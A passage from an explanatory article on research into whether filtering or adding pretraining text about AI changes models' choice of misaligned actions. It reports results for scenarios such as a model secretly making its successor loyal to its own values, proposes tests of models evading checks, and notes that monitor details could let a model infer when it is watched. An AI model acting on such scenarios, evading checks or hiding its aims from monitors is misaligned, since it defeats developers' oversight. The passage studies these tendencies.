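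Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, a *misaligned* one that went against the developers' intentions and an *aligned* one that respected them. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match the questions drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

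| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good behavior helped far more. The good examples also improved the model's results on the textbook questions, so it hadn't simply memorized answers. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the textbook questions. The unfiltered model's 45 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from random choices, so it is weak evidence that the model preferred misbehavior.

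The differences mostly survived fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

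Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2 percent misaligned choices after fine-tuning compared with 13.2 percent. This is convenient for developers, but adding bad examples late also raised the rate of misaligned choices, so tendencies may be easy to change in either direction.

### From choosing an action to finding one

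These results don't show whether filtering would stop a strong planner from working out a deceptive strategy. Each question describes the misaligned action in full, along with its advantage. A model doesn't have to come up with the idea of hiding its intentions or work out how, so even a model that had never read about scheming AI could choose that action. The filtered model chose the misaligned action on 22 to 31 percent of questions.

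Tice and colleagues say that their tests measure "propensities rather than execution" and that their models lack the abilities that realistic tests would require, such as using tools and reasoning over long documents. The best-behaved model was also trained on more text about misbehavior than the filtered one, because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Those documents may have taught the model more about strategies even as they made it less inclined to use them.

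Testing Soares's argument would require stronger models, some trained with text about AI and some without it. Researchers could give them long tasks in which evading a check would help, without mentioning evasion, and count how often each model got around the check. They could then repeat the tasks and tell the models to evade the check, which would measure ability. If filtering reduced evasion only when the models weren't told to evade, it would have changed a tendency that further training or a strong incentive might restore. If evasion also stayed rare when they were told to try, even as the models grew more capable, that would be evidence against Soares.

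Filtering may still be useful for precise facts about how developers supervise a system. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. Such facts resemble the biology knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed, because they are specific and come from relatively few documents. A system could still learn them with a search tool, or by trying different behavior and seeing which attempts its monitors block.
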